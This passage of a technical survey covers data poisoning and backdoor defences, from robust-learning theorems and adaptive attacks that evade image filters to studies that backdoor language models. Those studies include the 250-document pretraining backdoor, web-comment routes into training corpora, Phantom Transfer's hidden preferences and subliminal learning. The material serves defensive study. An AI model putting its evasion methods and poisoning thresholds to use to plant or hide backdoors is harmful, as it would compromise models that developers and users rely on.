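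Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and Ma avoid the problem by learning a separate boundary for each pair of classes, which makes 45 boundaries for ten classes. Each boundary casts a vote for one of its two classes, and the class with the most votes wins. The running time is now manageable, but one false label can do harm in every comparison that involves it, so the analysis may count it up to k times. Apart from constants, logarithmic factors and the chosen ε, the error is at most

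k^(3/2) · √opt

If the best classifier is wrong on 1% of the corrupted data, the error bound is 0.52 for three classes and 3.2 for ten. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound for ten classes guarantees nothing. It would fall to 10% only if the best classifier were wrong on 0.001% of the corrupted data, or one example in 100,000.

A more refined algorithm gives an error proportional to opt itself for three classes. For more than three, it does so only if each pair of classes shares a boundary of reasonable size, without other classes taking up the space where the two would meet.

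### Guarantees for well-separated clusters

Other researchers allow the attacker to change inputs as well as labels, and assume instead that the clean data form compact clusters with wide gaps between the classes. Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, did this for two classes. (This is Jie Shen, not the Shen who co-invented trimmed loss.) The method gives each example a weight q_i between 0 and 1, then minimises the reweighted hinge loss

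Σ_i q_i · max(0, 1 − y_i w · x_i)

The weights must keep the weighted data from varying too much in any direction. They can be found without knowing which examples are corrupt, because outliers that pull in the same direction add variance, which forces some of their weights down. Sever also relies on this added variance, but it works in rounds, while Shen computes the weights once and trains once.

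Without assumptions about the data, no algorithm can guarantee an error of ε if the attacker controls more than a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples, which is 0.99% for an error of 1%. Most earlier guarantees had a similar limit, so a defender who wanted a lower error could tolerate less corruption. In others, the tolerance depended on the margin, the size of the gap between the classes. Shen proved that with both assumptions together, a defender can tolerate a fixed share of corruption however small the desired error, although the gap must widen slowly as that error shrinks.

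The fixed share in the theorem is 1/2³², or about one example in 4.3 billion. Under its formula, the theorem also requires roughly ten trillion training examples for 784 features, a target error of 1% and a 1% chance of failure. Shen made little effort to improve these constants, but adds that the method could not tolerate a share close to one half in any case.

Adhikari and Zeng (2026) extended the approach to any number of classes in *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers*. Given the hardness result for three labels, they looked for natural conditions under which robustness for two classes carries over to more. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) lists their work among the extensions of Shen's.

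Their attacker is as strong as the one in Sever's theorem. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Group the inputs into clusters without looking at the labels, using a clustering method that tolerates outliers and limits how widely each cluster can spread.
2. Find the most common label in each cluster, and delete every example in the cluster that has a different one.
3. Pool the clusters that share a label.
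4. Minimise the multiclass hinge loss on the remaining examples.

The first two steps act as a filter. They resemble the check that compares an example's label with those of its 10 or 20 nearest neighbours, but they use whole clusters instead. The algorithm thus combines detection and rejection with ordinary training, although its guarantee, like Sever's, applies to the final model.

### How much corruption the multiclass theorem allows

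Adhikari and Zeng guarantee an error of at most ε, with high probability, if the corrupt share is no more than

η = 1 / (4096 k²)

| Classes | Largest corrupt share | Dataset size at which one example may be corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0061% | 16,384 |
| 10 | 0.00024% | 409,600 |
| 43 | 0.000013% | 7.6 million |
| 200 | 0.00000061% | 164 million |

For a ten-class dataset of 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10, the limit is 0.12 of an image, so the theorem doesn't cover even one poisoned image. For two classes, the limit is about 260,000 times as high as Shen's and the attacker is stronger, but the limit is still less than one of the 13,007 training images of 1s and 7s.

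Theorists nevertheless call this a constant rate, because the tolerated share doesn't shrink as the number of features grows or as the defender asks for a lower error. It does shrink as the number of classes, k, grows, but by convention they treat k as a fixed property of the task. A rate can be constant in this sense and still be too small to be useful.

The k² comes from two opposing pulls on the model, one from clean examples and one from the poison. Almost every clean example has a group of other clean examples around it with the same label and similar scores for every class. If the trained model misclassified the example, the whole group would pull the model towards the right answer. All the pulls must balance at the end of training, so the poison would have to cancel the group's pull.

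The group contains at least 0.045n/k of the n training examples, since each class has only about 1/k of the data. After filtering, the remaining poison can influence the model no more than about 2n√η clean examples would. At the permitted η, this is 0.031n/k, which is too few to cancel the group's influence, so the model cannot have misclassified the example.

The square root arises because the proof limits the poison only through its variance. By the same algebra as for Sever, if a share η of the examples adds σ² to the variance, those examples can pull with a force of σn√η. Doubling the number of classes halves the size of each clean group, so √η must halve and η must fall to a quarter.

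Adhikari and Zeng consider this one of the main limitations of their method, and leave open whether a tolerance proportional to 1/k is achievable. With that tolerance and the same constant of 4096, the theorem would cover one poisoned image among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

The conditions on the clean data are also strict. The classes must be roughly equal in size, and the correct class must outscore every other by a wide margin. For ten classes and a target error of 1%, the margin must be at least 250 times the largest standard deviation within a cluster. If the clusters have thin tails, as Gaussian clusters do, about 63 times is enough. Photographs of cats and dogs are far less separated than this in raw pixels. A frozen encoder helps, but even in DINOv2's features, some of CIFAR-10's dogs lie among the cats.

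Partition-and-vote has no such requirements. Levine and Feizi certified half of their CIFAR-10 predictions against nine poisoned training images, a share of the training set about 74 times what Adhikari and Zeng's theorem allows for ten classes. The certificate guarantees less, since it covers only individual predictions. But it holds for neural networks on ordinary photographs, and a defender can calculate it for a particular dataset without knowing how the clean data are distributed.

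## Testing a filter against an attacker who knows it

Most of the tests described so far used attacks that were not designed to evade the filter. They give only a lower bound on the possible damage, since a better attack may do much more. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) reports that poisoning defences are often easy to overcome with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks adjusted to the defence. Dey and Islam cite a 2025 review that identifies the lack of such attacks as a weakness in tests of backdoor defences.

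An informed attacker knows which filter the defender uses and designs the poison to pass it. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that relying on secrecy is poor security practice and that a determined attacker can often work out how a system operates, so it is reasonable to assume this much knowledge. If the same poison can get past all the common filters, the attacker may not need to know which one is in use.

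### One set of poison against five filters

Koh and colleagues tested five filters against an attacker who knew them, in a paper released in 2018 and published in a journal in 2022. Two were the sphere and slab rules. The third deleted the examples with the highest loss under a model trained on all the data. The fourth found the main directions in which the data vary and deleted the examples that those directions described worst. The fifth deleted examples that were far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. The researchers used the poisoned data to set each filter's definition of normal, and each filter deleted 5% of each class.

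The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data, or about 124 emails on the Enron spam set and 750 reviews on IMDB. Koh and colleagues judged each attack by its result against the filter that stopped it best, so the same poison had to get past all five filters. Test error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. On Enron, each filter deleted about 213 emails, more than the attacker had added, but enough poison remained to cause this rise in error.

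The attacks place poisoned points close together, so each has near neighbours and the model is more likely to fit them than it would a single odd point. The attacks also keep the points inside the region that the sphere and slab rules allow. With only 3% poison, the class averages hardly move, so the attacker can work out that region in advance from the clean data.

Both ideas matter. When Koh and colleagues removed the clustering from one attack, error on Enron stayed at or below 11% against two of the filters. An improved version of an earlier attack by Steinhardt and colleagues reached only 10% error against the filter based on loss. Anyone who tested that filter with only the earlier attack would have greatly underestimated the risk.

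The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test set and the model's settings. Hiding the test set from the attacker helped only a little, as the strongest attack still raised error on Enron to 19%. When the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker expected, the loss filter prevented much of the damage, but the other filters did no better than before. Stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights that limits the influence of any single example, often made the attack more damaging, because the model was less able to fit both the clean data and the poison.

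These experiments used linear classifiers. The attacks were less effective on two tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, for which Steinhardt and colleagues had already proved limits on what an attacker could do.

### Proving a limit on the damage

A certificate gives an upper bound on the damage instead of a lower one. Suppose the filter accepts a fixed region F that the poison cannot change. Take any model θ, not necessarily the one the defender will end up with. If the attacker adds εn points from F to n clean examples, the total loss of θ on all the data, divided by n, is at most

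U(θ) = L(θ; C)/n + ε · max_{(x, y) ∈ F} ℓ(θ; x, y)

where L(θ; C) is the total loss on the clean data C and ℓ is the loss on a single point. The second term assumes that every poisoned point is the worst one the filter allows.

Training chooses the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss divided by n is at most U(θ). No example has a negative loss, so the model's loss on the clean data alone is also at most U(θ). The bound therefore holds whatever poison the attacker picks, and the defender can look for the θ that gives the lowest bound.

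For example, suppose some model has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any point in F. With ε = 0.3, the bound is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. Under the hinge loss, every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the trained model can misclassify at most 8% of the clean examples.

To find a good θ, Steinhardt and colleagues repeatedly look for the allowed point that the current model fits worst, then adjust the model to fit it better. These points also form an attack, so the method produces both an upper and a lower bound. With 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, they certified an error of at most 7% for telling 1s from 7s and at most 10% for telling dogs from fish. The most damaging attack they tried produced an error of 4%.

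The certificate holds only if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), which excludes neural networks. There must also be enough clean data for the training loss to predict the test loss, and the filter must not delete clean examples that the model needs. A strict filter could break this last condition, and Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of thresholds that remove 30% of the data. The calculation also needs the clean data, so they recommend it for comparing filters during design, not as a guarantee for a system in use.

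### When poison moves the boundary

The bound gets weaker when the defender estimates F from the poisoned data, because the poison can then move F. The second term of U(θ) has to cover every set of poisoned points that would pass the filter those points help to create. Such a set can do far more damage than the worst point in a fixed region, and the upper and lower bounds may no longer meet.

On 1s and 7s, poison equal to 5% of the clean data could raise the average training loss to at most 0.12, which limits the error to about 12%. With 30% poison, an actual attack reached the 40% error mentioned earlier, almost six times the limit certified for the fixed filter.

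The certificate also depends on the dataset. Under the sphere rule, the highest hinge loss that an allowed point with label y can have is

1 − y θ · μ_y + r_y‖θ‖

(or zero, if this is negative), where μ_y is the class average and r_y the radius. Every feature in which clean examples vary adds to their distance from the average, so the defender needs a larger radius to keep them. A feature that is irrelevant to the task gives the attacker more room without moving the classes further apart.

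This is why even a fixed filter failed to protect IMDB in the test described earlier. The reviews have 114 times as many features as the digits, and their class averages lie close together. The slab rule helps little because it restricts only one direction. Steinhardt and colleagues' upper bound for IMDB was far above what their attack achieved, partly because the calculation allowed fractional word counts, which no real review can have.

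### Backdoors that do not stand apart

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all rely on the poisoned network separating poisoned from clean examples in its feature space. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could prevent this separation without controlling training.

They reasoned that the two groups separate because the network learns the trigger as a shortcut that overrides everything else in the image. Their attacks leave the correct label on some of the images that carry the trigger, which makes the shortcut less reliable, so the network also has to use the rest of the picture. They also vary the trigger between images, which spreads out the group of poisoned images.

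The table compares an ordinary patch trigger with the adaptive version on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 mislabelled images, or 0.3% of the training set, and the figures are averages over three runs. SCAn is another filter that looks for two groups within a class.

| Filter | Ordinary patch: poison found | Ordinary patch: attack success after retraining | Adaptive patch: poison found | Adaptive patch: attack success after retraining |
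|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.9% | – | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 1.1% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 1.0% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 0.8% | 0% | 94.8% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 92% throughout, so it gave no warning that the filters had failed.

A second attack blended a faint picture into each image. SPECTRE found 96% of the poisoned images in the ordinary version of the attack and 7% in the adaptive version. Activation clustering and SCAn found none in either.

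The correctly labelled trigger images used to hide the blended attack also weakened it. Without them, the attack succeeded 89% of the time, and SPECTRE detected 67% of the poison. The success rate fell to 77% with 150 of these images and 57% with 450. Both adaptive attacks also became easier to detect as Qi and colleagues increased the number of mislabelled images towards 1,000. Even with 150 mislabelled images, the poisoned and clean images did not overlap completely in feature space, so a better filter might still tell them apart.

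Zhao and Wressnegger's coreset method, described earlier, cut the success rate of the adaptive blended attack to 5.7%. But they poisoned 5% of the training set, which makes this attack easier to detect. A label check with a frozen encoder might also work, because the images that install the backdoor still have wrong labels, but Qi and colleagues tested only filters that use the poisoned network's features.

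### An attacker with the defender's code

An attacker can also evade a filter that uses a frozen encoder by running the same encoder. Dey and Islam gave their attacker the encoder, the scoring rule, the threshold and the defender's own code. The attacker ruled out false labels that would look suspicious, then chose those most useful to the backdoor from the rest.

For dogs relabelled as cats, the prototype margin had produced the safest models against an unaware attacker, but it recovered only 1.4% of the false labels placed to evade it. Neighbour disagreement recovered 58.5% of the same labels. This comparison favours neighbour disagreement, which the attacker was not trying to evade, but it does seem harder to evade. Under the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could place 579 false labels that passed the prototype margin and only five that passed neighbour disagreement. Dey and Islam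 attribute this to the score's coarser steps, which leave little room for fine adjustments.

Switching to the score that the attacker had not targeted brought no clear gain. The table shows attack success, averaged over three runs, after each filter deleted 5% of the data and the model was retrained.

| Score the attacker evaded | Defender used neighbour disagreement | Defender used prototype margin |
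|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Prototype margin | 22.2% | 24.2% |

Neighbour disagreement did about two points better in both rows, but three runs are too few to be confident of such a small difference. Neither filter achieved much by deleting examples, since attack success was only four or five points higher with no filter.

However, evading the filter made the backdoor much less effective. Even with no filter applied, these attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with 94.7% for an attacker who ignored the filter. When trucks were relabelled as deer, success fell from 99.9% to 1.7% if the attacker only had to avoid labels that more than 90% of an image's neighbours contradicted. A filter can therefore reduce the damage even when it catches almost none of the poison, because it restricts what the attacker can use.

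The defence might be less effective against a stronger attacker. The attacker in this test chose which images to relabel but not their false labels, and did not redesign the attack around the filter. Dey and Islam therefore do not claim that their defence withstands informed attackers in general.

### Can any filter tell a trigger from a feature?

All these attacks exploit a particular way of measuring what is normal. A better measure would not remove the problem, because the earlier argument by Khaddaj and colleagues, that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions, applies to every measure. An attacker may have added the hats in a set of cat photographs, or the owners may have put them on their cats. If the files are identical in both cases, a filter that uses only the files must make the same deletions in both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

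The tennis ball is one of many natural triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor in models trained on clean data, including small patches that change the model's answer. Deleting poisoned data cannot remove these weaknesses. It also cannot remove the backdoors described in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), which a dishonest trainer adds while building the model.

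However, a defender often knows something about the attacker or the data that the files alone do not reveal.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

Khaddaj and colleagues turn their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, into something a defender can measure. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples with some feature after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The feature's strength at k is

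s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding one photograph of a rare dog breed to the training data can noticeably improve accuracy on that breed, while adding one that contains sky changes very little. An attacker who can add only a few examples needs a strong trigger. If 500 poisoned images raise attack success from 0 to 90%, each adds 0.18 percentage points on average.

Measuring g directly takes a lot of computation. To illustrate g for a red square planted in 1% of CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their practical filter approximates the calculation and removes the examples that contain the strongest feature. They prove a guarantee for the approach and report that it works against various standard attacks. But every dataset has a strongest feature, so on clean data the same rule would delete useful examples.

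The isolated-gradient filter of Yang and colleagues relies on the attacker changing each image only slightly, which excludes attackers who can paste a hat onto a photograph or change its label. The attacker may know the model's design, the training settings and the defence, but cannot control the random starting parameters or the order of the examples. However, Yang and colleagues tested the filter mainly against existing attacks, not new ones designed to avoid isolated gradients.

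If a defender fits the filter only to trusted examples, poison in the rest of the training data cannot change it. Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without making the filter reject unusual clean examples. They also describe an older method that uses each example's arrival time and assumes that an attack affects only short periods. A patient attacker could break that assumption by spreading the poison over a longer time.

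According to Khaddaj and colleagues, partition-and-vote works well only if a model can reach good accuracy using features that appear in more examples than the attacker can poison. They consider this assumption unrealistic for real datasets, where many useful features are rare, and say this is why the method can certify robustness only against small attacks without losing much accuracy.

### A test procedure

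The earlier advice on retraining and comparing filters still applies. A test against an informed attacker also needs the following steps:

1. **State what the attacker knows and can change.** Say whether the attacker has the filter's code, the threshold, the encoder, the clean data and the training settings, and whether they can alter labels, inputs or both. Start with an attacker who knows everything, then withhold one item at a time to find out which secrets matter.
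2. **Set both budgets in advance.** Fix how much poison the attacker may add and how much data the filter may delete. Low poison rates matter here because some attacks hide better when there is less poison.
3. **Design an attack for this filter.** Let the attacker run the filter's own code, and put real effort into the attack. With poison equal to 30% of the clean 1s and 7s, one of Koh and colleagues' attacks raised error by 7.5 percentage points, while the more specialised attack by Steinhardt and colleagues raised it by 39.
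4. **Run the attack without the filter.** Compare it with an ordinary attack of the same size to see how much effectiveness the attacker gave up in order to hide.
5. **Filter the data, retrain, and report attack success and clean accuracy.** For an availability attack, the loss of clean accuracy is itself the measure of success.
6. **Use the same set-up for every filter.** *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* found that the results of poisoning and backdoor attacks are highly sensitive to changes in the test conditions, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.
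7. **Report the result as the worst attack found so far.** Release the attack code, as Dey and Islam did, so that others can try to improve on it. If a certificate is available, report that too, because the worst possible damage lies between the two figures.

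## Screening text for language models

Many image filters compare an example with its label, but text for a language model usually has no label. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in web pages, books and code. In fine-tuning, the shorter stage that follows, it learns from pairs of instructions and responses, and an instruction can have thousands of good responses. A neighbour check can catch a photo of a dog labelled "cat", but it has no wrong label to find in a helpful answer that slightly favours one car maker.

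The *PoisonForge* benchmark (2026) measures attacks in which poisoned data makes a model mention something the attacker chose whenever it does a certain type of task. When 10 of 1,000 examples were poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of 12 models under its best settings, and the behaviour spread to other tasks in less than 0.5% of cases.

For text, whether a defence needs labels matters more than how many classes it can handle. A language model is formally a multiclass classifier, because at each step it chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens, but treating it as one doesn't help the defender. With k = 100,000, Adhikari and Zeng's formula gives a tolerance of about one corrupt example in 41 trillion, and their theorem requires classes of roughly equal size, while some tokens are far more common than others. Partition-and-vote is hard to apply to text because it counts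 identical answers, and two good summaries of the same article rarely match word for word.

### A fixed number of documents

A 13-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, trains on about 260 billion tokens, far more than anyone can read. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, and each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

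The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, although those 250 documents supplied 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. Halving or doubling the clean text for two of the smaller models left the number of poisoned documents needed roughly unchanged. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests.

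The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the attack, so 250 is not a universal threshold. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold for one fine-tuning backdoor at about 50. *SilentCall* (2026), which studied hidden tool calls in AI agents, found that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data.

Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers worked on the 250-document study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study also did not establish whether such backdoors survive the later stages of training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that one kind does. After clean post-training, their backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts for a model with 4 billion parameters, and on 13% for one with 0.6 billion.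 Those models were trained on about 240 times as much poisoned text as 250 of Souly's documents contain, though the backdoor still sometimes worked with close to Souly's amount.

### What a 99% filter leaves behind

Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones. A filter that catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones would miss two or three poisoned documents and delete a million clean ones. About one in 4,000 deleted documents would be poisoned, so nobody could usefully review the deletions by hand.

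This filter would still stop Souly's attack. The two or three poisoned documents it would miss are far fewer than the 100 that failed at every model size. Losing 1% of a web corpus probably does little harm unless the losses fall mainly on a rare language or subject.

The attacker can respond by supplying more. If a filter catches a share r of the poison, then m documents survive out of every

m / (1 − r)

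so 25,000 poisoned documents would leave 250. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make a similar calculation for a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. To beat a filter that catches 99.9% of poison, an attacker would need about 287 million poisoned tokens, which is only 0.0003% of the corpus. They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let too much through. But the filter has forced the attacker to produce a thousand times as much text, and a large group of documents that all teach the same thing should be easier to notice.

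Both calculations treat the detection of each document as independent. But documents from one attack tend to resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

### From a web comment to the training set

Developers already delete most of the web text they collect to improve quality. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text added by outsiders, such as comments under articles, would survive this filtering. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced existing comments with test text in the saved copies, without posting anything on live sites. They then ran the pages through the published filters used to build Dolma 3, a pretraining dataset.

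| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The true rate may be lower, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal. The estimate also comes from a single pipeline, and the large AI companies may collect and filter text differently.

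These filters remove poor pages but hardly distinguish poison from ordinary comments. Of the pages whose comments survived extraction, 5.5% passed all three filters with the test text and 7.2% with the original comments. Text in advertisements placed by ad networks, another route for poison, never reached the training data because it doesn't appear in the plain text that crawlers extract.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training. Rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs kept their meaning.

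Graf and colleagues trained models on text biased towards one of two competing companies. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning both models on clean data reduced these figures to 54.0% and 51.3%. Fine-tuning removed more of the bias in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked better in larger models. This may be because clean fine-tuning can overwrite a general preference but never activates behaviour that depends on a trigger.

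### Filters made for text

A word-frequency filter divides each word's count in the suspect data by its count in a reference set. If an invented trigger word occurs 500 times in the suspect data and once in the reference set, its ratio is 500, and the filter flags every example that contains it.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of L tokens, it is

exp(−(1/L) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

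where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would score around 100,000 or more. Souly's poisoned documents each contain hundreds of random tokens, so a perplexity filter ought to catch them, though the researchers left work on filtering to later studies. Fluent poison would pass.

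Defenders can also run the anomaly detectors described earlier, or ask a language model to judge each example. Paraphrasing keeps every example but has a second model rewrite each response, in the hope of destroying whatever wording the attack depends on.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) first tested word-frequency screening and a language-model judge on control datasets, most of which contained known attacks. In some tests the defender knew how the attack worked.

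| Data | Defender knew the attack | Word frequency: poison found | Word frequency: clean data flagged | Judge: poison found | Judge: clean data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean instructions and answers | No | – | 3.6% | – | 7.8% |
| Backdoor with an odd trigger word | No | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | Yes | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.07% |
| A dataset about Israeli dishes that changes the model more broadly | Yes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
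| Two codes hidden in answers to harmless quiz questions | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

The judge found every poisoned example in these attacks, including those that used hidden codes, for which it had the codebook. Counting words detected the poison only when it contained unusual words.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues' attack gives a model a preference for a chosen person, country or religion. The training data look like ordinary instructions with short answers and do not openly mention the target. In the main tests, the researchers fine-tuned four models on versions of a 52,000-example dataset, with Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom as the target. They then asked each model 50 versions of questions such as "Name your favourite religion". Models trained on a clean version almost never named the target.

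The word-frequency filter flagged between 4.1% and 5.4% of the poisoned examples, and the judge between 0.1% and 5.8%. These ranges include versions of both filters designed with full knowledge of the attack. The same kinds of filter flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, respectively, so a flag gave almost no indication that an example was poisoned.

The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on the filtered data. Both filters in the table used full knowledge of the attack.

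| Target | 10% deleted at random | Word frequency | Judge | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 80% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 88% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 20% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 52% | 56% | 44% |

Each figure is based on 50 questions, so differences of about ten points could be due to chance. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from the judge and paraphrasing as marginal, but this understates the effect of paraphrasing, which weakened the attack in most cases, though it never stopped it. On the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24%, but the figure for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

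Five further filters did no better on GPT-4.1 Mini, with one exception. Four of them, including spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE, left the attack succeeding 30% to 82% of the time. These four used features from a frozen encoder, and the three named methods are poorly suited to such features. The fifth, a classifier trained on real poison for all four targets, stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time.

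Every example in these main datasets was poisoned, so a filter that looks for an unusual minority had no normal majority for comparison, and removing the poison would have meant deleting the whole dataset. A company that buys all its fine-tuning data from one dishonest supplier could end up with such a dataset, but web comments are much less likely to produce one.

Phantom Transfer also depends on the share of poisoned examples, whereas Souly's attack depended on the number of poisoned documents. In a separate test, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones were as effective as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Adding clean data from elsewhere should therefore weaken Phantom Transfer, although it did little against Souly's backdoors. A version with a trigger still worked when half of the 50,000 examples were clean.

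Draganov and colleagues had too little computing power to test the significance of individual results. They did not try other training methods, such as reinforcement learning. The attack suits only datasets in which short answers are acceptable. They saw nothing suspicious in the examples, but did not formally test whether human reviewers would.

Nobody has identified what carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn the same faint associations between wording and subject during pretraining. Their attack builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs are unrelated to it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that the effect survives faithful paraphrasing. Training on paraphrases written by a model that prefers dolphins raised the preference for dolphins by 19 percentage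 points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 points when it contradicted the preference. A judge that screens text by its meaning would have no basis for removing these paraphrases.

Tracing a trait back to the responsible examples, as influence functions attempt to do, may not solve the problem either. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that data attribution does not reliably filter out subliminal learning.

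### Poison in crowdsourced examples

Many companies fine-tune models on conversations that users submit. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied how a contributor could poison this data to make the finished model reveal other people's questions. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of one model's training questions that they could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. The poisoned examples are sensible questions and answers in the right subject, so nothing in them is false or offensive.

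One study tested four filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones about mathematics. Three were anomaly detectors, applied to the instructions, the responses and the two together. Each detector's cutoff was meant to flag 2% of the examples, matching the poison rate. The fourth was a language-model judge that rated each example on relevance, safety, privacy and similar criteria.

Half of the ten resulting set-ups found no poison. The best set-up applied a detector called CVDD to the responses alone. It found only 38.8% of the poison, and 36.9% of what it flagged was poisoned. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two figures, was 0.378. A perfect filter would score 1, and random deletion would score about 0.02.

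The judge found 4.1% of the poison, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, which is no better than picking at random. Draganov's judge did well on the control attacks partly because those attacks contained something recognisably wrong, or because it had a description of them. Furukawa and Oprea's judge had no description of the attack, and the poisoned examples contained nothing recognisably wrong.

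### Captions as a partial label

Image-caption data fall somewhere between labelled images and free text. A caption belongs to no fixed set of classes, but a defender can still check it against the picture. Averaged over its 19 attack set-ups, *TraceGuard* did much better than three other filters:

| Filter | Poison found | Clean pairs deleted |
|---|---|---|
| *TraceGuard* | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% |
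| CLIPScore | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| Detect-CLIP | 7.4% | 3.8% |

CLIPScore measures only how well each caption fits its own picture, and an attacker can write a caption that fits. *TraceGuard* also compares each pair with the rest of the dataset. For one of its measurements, it finds the pairs with the most similar images, and then the pairs whose captions most resemble theirs. It then repeats the search in the opposite order, captions first. For a normal pair, both routes should lead to much the same part of the dataset. If P_x holds the weights linking each pair to its nearest images and P_y those linking it to its nearest captions, the disagreement for pair i is

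‖(P_x P_y)_i − (P_y P_x)_i‖

where the subscript picks out row i of each product.

After filtering and retraining, attack success was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 set-ups and at most 10% in 17. For one backdoor, an informed attacker used two alternative phrasings, which cut the share of poison found from 100% to 12.7% and raised attack success after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. For another, the attacker hid almost all the poison by altering both images and captions, but this also cut the attack's success without a filter from 87% to 8%.

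*TraceGuard* has missed poisoned data at rates below 5%, so it may not be able to find 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, a rate of 0.00025%.

### Why filter anyway, and what to add

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training set, more than producing enough of it. Even simple filters make this harder by catching odd trigger words and random text, and they add little to the cost of training a large model.

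Draganov and colleagues reply that filters are unreliable against sophisticated poisoning, and recommend combining them with provenance records and audits of the trained model.

A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from. Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers store the web address and collection time of each page, and the name of the model that wrote each synthetic example. The record lets a defender test a suspicious supplier's model or discard everything from that supplier, though it doesn't detect poison itself. That would have dealt with the fully poisoned datasets in *Phantom Transfer*, where picking out individual examples didn't work. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest occasionally planting known poison to check that nobody has tampered with the filters.

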